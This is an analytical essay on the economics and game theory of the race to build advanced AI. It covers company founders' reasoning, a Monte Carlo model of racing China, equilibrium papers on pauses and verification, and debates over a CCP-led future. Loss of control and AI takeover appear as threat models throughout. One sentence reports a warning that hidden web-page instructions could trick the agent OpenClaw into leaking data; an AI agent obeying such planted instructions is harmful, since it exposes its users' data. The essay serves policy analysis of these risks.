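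That model leaves out the benefits Anthropic claims. If its research makes every company's systems safer, its entry could reduce the overall risk even if it never leads. Brockman gave a different reason for wanting more entrants in 2016, arguing that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. A new company might therefore make a dictatorship less likely and an accident more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how much of its safety work the other companies adopt, and on how many of them would have raced just as hard if it had stayed out.

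In April 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft charter that included a way to limit the competition. Under the draft, OpenAI would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and would start helping it. Typically, this would happen when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the commitment covered only a rival that OpenAI trusted, and the founders had started OpenAI because they did not trust the leading rival.

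### Why they can all decide to race

Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk, has described the general pattern, which requires no secret bad intentions. Suppose the head of an AI company mainly fears that people with bad aims will misuse powerful AI, and believes their own company is the most ethical of those able to build it. Control of AGI would bring enormous power over everyone else, so they will want to get it before a less ethical rival does. They may also want to build defensive AI quickly, before weaker systems help large numbers of people make biological weapons.

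Campos adds that the same decision is among the worst possible for someone who mainly fears accidents, because racing leaves little time to understand a system or fix its faults. Restricting access can limit misuse, but it does not stop a system that its own makers fail to control. In the formula, a person who fears misuse gives rivals' futures a low value and pays little attention to the risk of losing control, so the calculation favours racing.

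Several founders can reason this way at once. Suppose three companies each have a one-in-three chance of leading, and each founder values their own lead at 0.8 and either rival's at 0.6. A push by one company raises its chance by ten percentage points, lowers each rival's by five, and adds one percentage point of loss-of-control risk. The numbers are invented, and the resulting table is the same for every founder.

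| Who pushes | Expected value by this founder's figures |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.667 |
| Only this founder's company | 0.680 |
| Only the two rivals | 0.634 |
| All three | 0.647 |

Each founder does better by pushing, whatever the rivals do. But when all three push, each has the same chance of leading as if nobody had pushed, and the risk is three points higher, so every founder is worse off by their own figures.

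At most one of the founders can be right about having the best company if they judge by the same standard. Founders who wanted very different futures could each be right by their own standards, but these founders all say they want AI that is safe and benefits everyone. If the first company is worth 0.8 and the other two 0.6, a push by the second lowers the expected value by 0.01 even before any added risk, because some of the ten points it gains come from the better company, while the second company's founder expects the push to raise the expected value by 0.02.

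A founder could correct for this by asking how likely it is that their own company is the best one. If they think all three companies are equally likely to be best, the expected gain is ⅓ × 0.02 − ⅔ × 0.01, which is zero, so no added risk is worth taking. If they have good evidence for a 60% chance, the gain is 0.008, and about 1.2 points of added risk would cancel it. A founder therefore needs evidence that the competitors don't also have. Their own sincerity doesn't qualify, because the competitors are probably sincere too.

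### Whether some companies are safer

Such evidence can exist, because the companies differ and people who have worked inside one may know things about it that outsiders do not. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified to concerns about Altman's record on safety, including his claim that one model did not need a safety review before release.

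The companies also differ clearly in what they have been willing to sell. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused. Anyone who worries about an American government misusing AI could reasonably place a higher value on a future in which Anthropic leads because of this. But the military got its AI from other companies, which weakens the argument that a principled leading company will change what the others do.

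Independent tests can compare how the companies' models behave, but they cannot measure what a company's owners would do with great power. Founders' opinions of each other don't help much either. Musk used to call Anthropic "evil". Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* that in May 2026, when xAI agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre, Musk wrote that nobody he had met there "set off my evil detector". Meeting the staff may have changed his mind, but he also had a financial reason to speak well of a new customer.

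### How the founders' forecasts turned out

Many of the founders' predictions were wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. In January 2018 Brockman believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Neither happened. Musk also warned in January 2018 that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. He was right to take Google seriously, since it is still one of the strongest competitors, but it has not built a large lead over the rest.

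The lead has changed hands quickly. OpenAI seemed securely ahead until the autumn of 2025, then Google's models overtook it, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic led in revenue from businesses, according to Axios. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which scored among the best models on important tests.

Musk had claimed that xAI would soon surpass almost every other company, but that forecast has done badly so far. LatestLY reports that on the witness stand he ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google and Chinese open models, all ahead of xAI. He may have been ranking them by size. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2026 xAI's Grok was about five months behind OpenAI's best model.

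In 2018 the founders compared Google with OpenAI and Tesla. Their largest error was to consider only existing companies. Anthropic, now one of the leaders, had not been founded, so adjusting the probabilities for the other companies could not have corrected the error. Anyone who lists the possible leaders today should leave some probability for a company that does not exist yet, and allow for the chance that their own project will train the people who start it.

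## A Monte Carlo comparison of racing China and standing back

The pseudonymous blogger niplav put numbers on how good futures under the United States and China would be, which OpenAI's founders never did for a future under Google. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) uses these numbers in a short computer program. In the results, published in July 2024, racing was slightly better than standing back, which surprised niplav. Trying for a joint project was better than racing if it had a 20% chance of success, but not if it had a 10% chance.

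### How the model works

The program compares three American strategies. The United States can race, stand back, or stand back and try to bring China into a joint project. If it only stands back, China builds the technology alone and more slowly. If it tries for a joint project and fails, China also builds the technology alone. The program scores outcomes on the earlier scale, where extinction is 0 and a successful joint project is 1.

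| Future | Mean loss-of-control risk | Mean value if humans keep control | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US first, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China first, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China first, no race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| Joint project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

The risk is higher for China because niplav thinks the problem of controlling AI gets less attention there. It is only twice as high because success may depend more on the problem's difficulty than on the effort put into it. A Chinese leader who became convinced of the danger could also probably get the whole government to act, while an American president's warning would turn into a party dispute. The value of 0.80 for a future led by China is high by the standards of this debate, partly because niplav expects nearly all governments to use the future badly.

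These results are averages, calculated by the Monte Carlo method. The program draws a random value for each input from a range, works out the result, and takes the mean over 100,000 runs. Each run also draws an arrival date for each country, and the country with the earlier date leads. The United States' date has a 70% chance of coming from a cluster around 2035 and a 30% chance of coming from a much wider one around 2060. This roughly matches a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median at the time was 2037. China's dates follow the same pattern, one year later.

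Anyone can check the averages without the program. The draws for risk and value are independent, so the mean of their product is simply the product of their means, which gives the last column of the table. The American chance of leading follows from the dates and is about 53%. Racing is therefore worth

$$0.53 \times 0.855 + 0.47 \times 0.640 = 0.754$$

and standing back is worth 0.722, both as published. If the bid for a joint project succeeds with probability *q*, it is worth *q* × 0.98 + (1 − *q*) × 0.722. That comes to 0.748 at a 10% chance and 0.774 at 20%, again as published. It equals the value of racing at about 12%, so the 20% in the post's summary is just the next figure its author tried.

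The random draws only add information about the spread. The value of a Chinese-led future has a wide range, so in some draws it falls below the value of extinction. This happens in about 3% of cases whether the United States races or stands back, so the danger of a very bad Chinese future doesn't favour either strategy in this model.

### What would change the answer

Racing scores only 0.03 higher than standing back, and fairly small changes in the assumptions reverse the order. Standing back does better if the American risk in a race rises from 10% to above about 16%, if the risk from an unhurried China falls from 15% to below about 11%, or if the American chance of leading falls below about 38%.

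That last input is the weakest part of the model. Because the program draws the two countries' dates independently, in 42% of cases one country's date comes from the early cluster and the other's from the late one. Gaps of 25 years are then common, and a one-year lead hardly matters. But if the technology turns out to be hard, it will be hard for both countries. niplav noticed the problem but at first found no easy way to fix it, then later linked the two dates and reported no perceptible change in the results. That is hard to explain unless the linked version still left the race close to even. If China arrives a year after the United States, give or take a year, the United States leads about 84% of the time and racing is worth 0.82.

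The age of the forecast matters much less than the size of the American lead. Moving both countries' dates forward by the same number of years changes nothing, since the program uses them only to decide who comes first. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had a tenfold advantage in computing power, and added that the advantage was growing and that China had no equivalent of the American boom in data-centre spending. Someone who concludes from this that the United States has a 90% chance of leading should value racing at about 0.83. A joint project would then need about a 43% chance of success to be the better choice.

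| Change to the inputs | Racing | Standing back | Chance of success the joint project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.722 | 12% |
| US has a 90% chance of leading | 0.834 | 0.722 | 43% |
| US as risky as China in a race (20%) | 0.704 | 0.722 | any |
| Both values of a Chinese lead halved | 0.605 | 0.361 | 39% |
| Risk of 60% in a race, 45% without one | 0.352 | 0.468 | any |

The last row uses the author's own beliefs. A footnote in the post estimates the risk that the model sets at 10% to be about 55%. In a later exchange with readers, the author put the overall risk at about 60%, mostly from races, and at about 45% if there is no race. On these figures, standing back is clearly better. Racing would still be worse even if an American lead were certain, because 0.4 × 0.95 is only 0.38. The conclusion in the post's title therefore follows from fairly ordinary risk estimates, but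 not from the author's own.

The author's later figures favour standing back because they put the risk 15 points higher with a race than without one, whoever leads. In the original inputs, a race raises the risk under a Chinese lead by 5 points, and an American lead then lowers it by 10. A higher level of risk would not reverse the result by itself. If racing and not racing were equally dangerous, raising the risk from 10% to 60% would shrink every value in proportion and leave their order unchanged.

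The model also leaves out the value of time. Compared with a racing United States, an unhurried China takes about 4 years longer to build the technology, and the joint project takes about 20 years longer. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would see a 20-year delay as a serious loss, while someone who expects it to kill everybody would see it as 20 more years of life. Either view could easily outweigh a difference of 0.03.

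### If China reacts

The program assumes that China is certain to come first if the United States stands back. That assumption is too strong, because a slower United States might still lead, or might make China slow down as well. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they warn that China could feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

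Suppose that an unhurried United States would run a 5% risk and produce a future worth 0.97, for an expected value of 0.92. The post gives no figures for this case, but these fit its author's ranking of outcomes. Standing back would then be as good as racing if the United States still had a 16% chance of coming first. If it had a 90% chance of winning an all-out race, it would need a 56% chance of winning at the slower pace for the two options to be equally good, which isn't absurd for a country with ten times China's computing power.

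In the program, the United States also has to stop racing before it knows whether China will agree to a joint project. A government could instead negotiate while it races and stop once there is a deal. If the talks failed, it would then be left with 0.754 instead of 0.722, so any chance of a deal would make them worthwhile. But a country that is still racing is probably a less convincing partner. If stopping first gives a 20% chance of a deal and negotiating during the race gives 5%, stopping first is still slightly better, at 0.774 against 0.766.

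Cheating, by contrast, would raise the chance of success that a joint project needs. If one deal in three ended with China secretly racing ahead, and that outcome was worth 0.64, the same as losing a race, the required chance would rise from 12% to about 22%.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who favour racing would reject the calculation at an earlier stage, because they think a deal is impossible. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither broke it. If they are right, the chance of a joint project is close to zero and the United States has to choose between racing and losing.

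*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when this is true. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration, by either country, lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the shared danger.

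A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, neither has a reason to accelerate while the other holds back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because the danger is already there and it can at least compete for the prize. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

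The values in the Monte Carlo model give an American *A* − *B* of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. If the United States raised its chance of leading from 50% to 70% by accelerating alone, it would gain 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. A race that added 5 percentage points of risk to a future worth roughly 0.9 would reduce expected value by about 0.045. This loss is larger than the gain, so on these numbers the United States is not in a prisoner's dilemma. The same would hold for China only if it valued an American lead about as highly as the United States values a Chinese lead in the model.

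Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with profits from ordinary AI in the meantime. If a country breaks the agreement, its rival accelerates permanently. This threat is strong while AGI is far away, because many rounds of profit are at stake, but it weakens as AGI gets closer. Suppose a country stands to gain 0.03 by accelerating, after counting the danger, and only the interim profits of the cautious pace hold it back. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the current round, those profits must exceed the profits of acceleration by about 0.003 to hold it back. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be 0.03. An agreement that rests on shared commercial benefits could therefore last for years and then break down as AGI gets close.

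### How sure each side must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to the strongest version of the objection, which comes from Hunter Ash. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can own bombs without using them. Building superintelligence, he says, is the same act as using it, so a country that kept its promise not to build it could not strike back at one that broke the promise. He concludes that the maths of deterrence fails unless the risk of losing control is well above 50%.

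The essay compares building with an option that the Monte Carlo model leaves out, in which nobody builds. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *q* the probability that the winner loses control. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, so Ash's figure depends on an assumption about values that few people would accept for human extinction.

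That last result sounds too good, and it is somewhat misleading. Losing matters as soon as a country is less than certain that its rival will hold back. The essay treats losing as exactly as bad as winning is good, and with its payoffs a country should hold back only if it believes its rival will do so with a probability of at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). With catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good:

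| Risk of losing control | Confidence needed that the rival holds back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

At the 10% threshold, an agreement makes sense only for a country that is completely sure its rival will keep to it. The essay says that checking on the other side is the hard part, but Ash's worry about a secret project is more serious than the essay's headline figure suggests.

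The nine-to-one ratio is also less cautious than it looks, because it means that the present state of the world is already worth 90% of what a winner would have. A commenter quoted alongside *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that the gain from victory might exceed the loss from catastrophe, since victory could bring control of resources far beyond Earth and might let an ageing leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying soon. A leader who thinks this way could find building attractive even at a 50% or higher risk of catastrophe.

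Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reached a similar conclusion from the assumptions of those who want to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, they argue, racing for it makes both war between the great powers and loss of control more likely. States that care most about survival should then prefer a deal, and distrust would be the main obstacle. Adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could also create the conditions for cooperation in the 2026 RAND model, in which the United States and China otherwise end up sabotaging each other.

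### Four possible outcomes

These models treat the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one of them to be ahead. Each country either races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. A pause here means developing with full precautions, so a country that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does there is no risk. Four quantities decide what happens:

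- the capability gap, which is how far the frontrunner is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of lost control, *C*, where a safe win is worth 1;
- uncertainty, which decides how easily the country that is behind can still win.

The paper describes this last quantity as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in its equations, so the quantity measures how far luck can make up for a gap.

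For any combination, the model shows which pairs of choices are stable, meaning that neither country would gain by changing its choice alone. In what the paper calls Preemption, only a mutual race is stable. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it would probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because that is its only chance to win. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable.

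The paper's formulas give the following ranges of *C* when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty.

| Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A moderate lead makes a pause harder to reach, because the laggard has more to gain from racing against a rival that has slowed. It also makes the pause depend less on trust, because above 4.3 the frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then follow. With a large lead, trust no longer matters, and the danger is that the laggard doesn't mind the risk.

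In an even race, a pause becomes easier if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the *C* at which a pause can hold from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. A pause becomes harder if racing adds only 5 points of risk instead of 15, which raises that *C* to 2.9.

In this table a win scores 1, a defeat 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, and *C* can be calculated from the same judgments as the earlier results. In the Monte Carlo model, the United States values its own win at 0.95, a Chinese win at 0.80 and extinction at 0. Rescaling so that a US win scores 1 and a Chinese win 0 puts extinction at −5.3, so *C* is 5.3. An even race then falls under Trust, and a race with a clear frontrunner falls under Safe Harmony. If a Chinese win is worth less than about 0.58 on the original scale, however, *C* drops below 1.6 and no pause can hold in an even race. How much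 each country values a future led by the other therefore determines both whether it wants to race and whether it will keep an agreement. China's *C* depends on what China thinks of a future led by the United States, and the paper has no evidence on that.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as very harmful, and that a stable moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. They point to the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year and the AI safety institutes that followed. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence comes mostly from Western countries and largely from 2023 and 2024. It shows that governments were willing to sign statements and set up institutes, which required little sacrifice. A government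 that put *C* at 5 would probably give up something valuable, and the paper cites no case of this.

### When racing and restraint are both stable

A single choice between racing and pausing is a crude model of a competition that lasts for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any moment. The developers are companies that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

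Each developer picks a speed between 0 and 1, where 1 is racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while safety research can handle the most advanced system. Once it can't, a disaster that ends both developers' profits can strike at any time, and it becomes more likely as that system gets further ahead of safety research. A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. "Pacing" means that both developers advance only as fast as safety research.

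What happens depends on the hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the point where safety research has kept up:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not;
- from there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

When both developers race instead of pacing, each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so the net benefit to each is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is greater than that, both would rather pace. But if one developer's rival will race no matter what, that developer suffers from the rival's progress either way. It would give up the full (1 − *g*)*α* by slowing down, so it will do so only if the hazard is greater still.

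The range in which either outcome can occur is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it is widest when rivals do each other the most harm. In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half of racing speed, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, within that range. A leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up with only about 1.5% less than if it had raced. That difference is enough to keep both racing, although both would be better off pacing.

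Faster safety research lowers both limits and so makes restraint easier. But the paper's pacing strategy requires a developer that is ahead to give up its lead, which is uncomfortable for the United States. The leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and only then do they advance together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing instead. An American government that wanted to use its advantage in computing power to secure a deal might therefore have to offer that advantage as part of the deal, and might have to do so before AI gets far ahead of safety research.

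### Secrecy and trust

All of this assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that keep new systems secret for a while before releasing them. A developer can then break the agreement and build a lead before its rival notices. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, but in the middle range it survives only a short one. With the same profits and safety speed as in the example above, pacing can withstand a delay about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Governments that are only moderately worried about losing control would therefore need much quicker inspections than very worried ones.

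*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), starts from a remark by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, he answered, "I think so." In the paper's model, a developer that stops cannot start again, and it isn't sure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust in the rival is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. If trust is high, two rational developers will almost certainly stop.

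Much better monitoring helps an agreement hold, but at moderate levels of trust a small improvement can destroy an agreement that would have held without it. This is because a developer that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second. Only a larger improvement restores the agreement. A government planning inspections should probably aim to detect a hidden project within weeks, rather than settle for an annual report.

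These models imply that the probability of the United States and China agreeing depends on inspections, trust and how dangerous each government believes a race to be, but none of them gives that probability. The Monte Carlo model treats it as fixed, at 10% or 20%. On that model's figures, raising the chance of a joint project from 10% to 20% adds 0.026 to the value of seeking one. The United States would have to raise its chance of leading by 12 percentage points, with no increase in risk and no reaction from China, to add as much to the value of a race.

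## Estimates of how good a future led by China would be

Most of the results so far depend heavily on the value of a future led by China, which niplav set at 0.80 after a race. Hardly anyone else gives a number. People instead argue about what life under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would be like, how careful Chinese laboratories are, and what the party would do if an AI threatened its power.

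### Delaney's case for an American lead

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) is one of the few attempts to work through this question step by step. Oscar Delaney, an Australian who works on international AI governance, began by asking whether supporting the United States was just loyalty to a familiar country, and decided that an American lead really would be better.

Delaney judges a future by the welfare of everyone in it and gives no separate credit for democracy or human rights. By that standard, some common complaints about the CCP matter less. Its persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs is a terrible wrong, but in a future with trillions of people, nearly all of them culturally Chinese, persecuted minorities would be a tiny share of the population. Repression might also ease, because a government that nobody can overthrow has less to fear from protest. A superintelligent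 planner could probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine. Delaney therefore tentatively expects the average person in a CCP-led future to live fairly well.

The argument about repression is shaky, as Delaney partly admits. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure, and free speech that cannot change anything may not be worth much.

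Most of the case for the United States rests on moral progress. Over the past few centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and Delaney thinks most of these changes started in the West. The best futures may require more such changes, which seem less likely where one person or a few people hold all the power. A future under the CCP could therefore be pleasant for most people and still miss nearly all the possible value. Delaney attributes the lower chance of moral progress to China's system of government, not its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal.

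How much this argument matters depends on how much better an excellent future would be than a comfortable but stagnant one. Suppose that an American lead has a 30% chance of producing an excellent future worth 1, that a Chinese lead has a 10% chance, and that both otherwise produce a stagnant one. If the stagnant future is worth 0.8, the American lead is worth 0.86 and the Chinese lead 0.82. If the stagnant future is worth only 0.1, the figures are 0.37 and 0.19. Two people who agree on every fact about China can therefore disagree about whether its lead would be slightly worse than America's or only half as good.

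Delaney also expects a Chinese lead to make loss of control more likely. Fewer people in China seem to understand the danger well. Since the United States is ahead now, China could probably gain only a small lead, with both countries racing recklessly. Like Aschenbrenner, Delaney thinks a large American lead could leave time for safety work, because a three-month pause is easier with a year's lead than with a month's. If the Chinese state ran all AI development, Chinese companies would have less reason to race each other, but Delaney thinks this effect is fairly weak.

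The point about narrow leads is reasonable, but it is only a reason to fear losing a close race. If the United States stood back, China would have no rival close behind it and more time for safety work, and the argument doesn't show that China would be careless in that situation.

Delaney could not decide which leader would make war more likely. A large American lead might persuade China that fighting was hopeless, or it might make China desperate.

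In the discussion that followed, Delaney was fairly confident that an American-led future would be better, but quite uncertain how much better. The essay still endorses denying China the computing power it needs for AI. But justifying a policy that could provoke China requires an estimate of how much better an American lead would be.

### Replies about values and government

The computer engineer Wei Dai was torn, but thought a CCP-led future might be slightly preferable, despite the Dai family's history with the party. Delaney had argued in the West's favour that utilitarianism and concern for future generations are more common there. Dai replied that the views Delaney would most strongly reject are also more common there, such as the belief that some acts and even thoughts deserve eternal punishment. Dai also doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI. It might give way to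 concentrated power, or groups with enormous computing resources might break away and live by their own rules.

Dai's second worry is that the freedom pluralism gives communities to discover better values could also let some of them do something horrible to the people or digital minds under their control. Another reader, Elias Au-Yeung, suggested that outcomes would vary more under an American lead, so the very worst ones might be more likely too.

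Other readers questioned how Delaney described China. Joseph Chu pointed out that Mohism, an ancient Chinese school of thought, closely resembled utilitarianism. Kevin Xia thought that China might switch to meat substitutes more readily than the United States, where they could become a political issue, and Delaney found this plausible. The commenter titotal objected that the essay treats the CCP's present values as permanent, although China's leaders have changed their outlook several times in a century. Delaney replied that superintelligence could let rulers make their values permanent.

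Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing the values of the few people in charge of each country instead, especially whether they would use AI to become wiser. Those values matter most if AI concentrates power whichever country leads. The essay hardly discusses this. Delaney agreed that American democracy could decay further, perhaps with AI's help, but preferred that risk to leadership by a country that is already autocratic.

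Some of the disagreement is easier to check, because there is survey data. A reader called Arepo looked up the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives. China scored 5.9 and ranked 68th of 147, below South Korea (6.0) and Taiwan (6.7). Chu replied that China had come first in a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos, but gave up much of this argument on learning that Ipsos polls only online and so misses much of the poorer half of the country. The more reliable World Happiness Report score fits Delaney's guess that most people under the CCP live reasonably well, though it can't show how they would live once the party no longer needed their work.

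### Who would share the wealth

Chu's strongest argument was about a future in which AI does nearly all the work, so its owners could take nearly all the income. In the United States, those owners might be a few companies, with everyone else living on whatever payments the owners allowed. The CCP is at least nominally communist, so it might try to share the wealth widely once machines made that affordable. Chu admitted that the party could also keep the wealth for itself.

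Delaney replied that people who are no longer useful to the economy need political power to protect themselves, which requires democracy. Delaney thought the CCP would probably still provide for its people, but that it would be more surprising if the United States let its people fall into serious poverty than if the CCP did.

An earlier discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), contains better evidence on both sides. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has run campaigns against inequality and corruption. But he also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and in recessions has preferred investing in strategic industries to giving people money. One participant thought that Americans who lost their jobs to AI would vote for large payments, and that the US could change direction completely within a few elections. That seems plausible if elections still decide who controls the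 AI.

Both sides of this argument mostly concern what a government owes its own citizens. But about four in five people live outside China and the United States. For them, a leader's willingness to share with foreigners matters more, and neither a communist party's programme nor an American election gives them a say in it.

### A survey on eternal punishment

Dai's claim about eternal punishment is partly empirical. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and Harris (2026) surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept only 1,084, dropping people who failed either of two attention checks, did not report answering honestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped people whose answers were badly inconsistent, such as anyone who said that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves unbearable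 pain forever.

Althaus and Harris use "consistent and concerning" for people who agreed with a statement in favour of eternal punishment, chose "Forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
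| The world should have a system for inflicting unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Replying to Dai, Althaus gave rates of about 16–19% for China and 10–14% for the United States. Dai had assumed that the United States had the higher rate. China's higher rate is surprising because most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

Dai then found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain, and suspected that many people had clicked at random. Althaus explained that the table included nearly everyone who had taken the survey. Among those who passed the checks, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. Dai was not fully satisfied, because if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the ones who passed might also have been less careful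 than the Americans.

Harris answered that random clicking would rarely produce the required combination, and the arithmetic supports this. A random answer has a three in seven chance of agreeing with the statement and a one in eleven chance of being "Forever", and nearly any position on the last scale counts as 1% or more. About 4% of random clickers would therefore qualify, which would lower the Chinese rate. People who always choose the most extreme answer are a bigger worry, but many of them would have failed the consistency check because their two percentages added up to far more than 100. Harris also reported that the share of consistent and concerning answers hardly changed when the sample included people who had failed the attention checks.

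The recruitment is a more serious problem. Althaus and Harris recruited their American and British participants through the online service Prolific, and their Chinese participants through another service, Positly. Of the Americans on Prolific, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of a group of Americans on Positly. The Positly figure is closer to the national one. Some of the difference between countries may therefore come from the use of different services. The survey is decent evidence that the desire for eternal punishment exists outside the West, but weak evidence that it is more common in China.

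It also measures the wrong people if a small group ends up in control. Ordinary people's wishes would have more influence in a democracy, where even 10% of voters can matter. Althaus and Harris describe the CCP as a pragmatic technocracy that has left Mao's fanaticism behind and lacks the religious fanaticism they fear most, though they still call it authoritarian and hostile to democracy.

Someone who gives great weight to extreme suffering could still find this decisive. If a future with deliberate eternal torture is worth −10, each extra percentage point of probability that a leader creates one lowers the expected value of that leader's future by about 0.11. In niplav's model, the gap between an American and a Chinese future is 0.15. But nobody has a good way to estimate from survey answers how likely a government would be to create such a future.

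### Whether fear of losing power would make the party stop

In June 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power forever, so it should see a superintelligent AI that it can't control as a threat much like an invading army. On this view, the worse someone thinks the party's motives are, the more they should trust it to shut such a system down. The writer drew on remarks by Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, and thought that the party would put officials inside companies to watch for trouble, whereas the US government would probably act only after a public scandal.

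The writer pointed out that China had turned down some advanced American chips to build up its own industry, and that its courts had protected workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI. These examples suggest that Beijing will put other goals ahead of the fastest possible AI progress. But China's own chips could help it race later, and the court rulings concern jobs. The writer gave no example of Beijing stopping a model because its makers might lose control of it.

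Chinese agencies can react quickly to new AI products. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in March 2026 the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick an AI agent called OpenClaw into leaking data, and that a week later the Ministry of State Security issued a guide to using it safely. Chu also recalled an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, described meeting a member of the CCP's Politburo who took the possibility of an AI takeover very seriously. Hinton thought China was more likely than the United States to do something about it.

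The weak point is that bad news might not reach the top. Officials in authoritarian systems often hide problems, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and someone who warned the Chinese public might go to prison. An engineer would have to report the danger to superiors, who might not want to hear it during a race. Even if the party is more willing than Washington to stop dangerous projects, it may not stop more of them if it learns of fewer. For example, if Beijing learned of half of all dangerous projects in time and stopped 80% of those, it would stop 40% overall. Washington would also stop 40% if it learned of 80% in time and stopped half of those.

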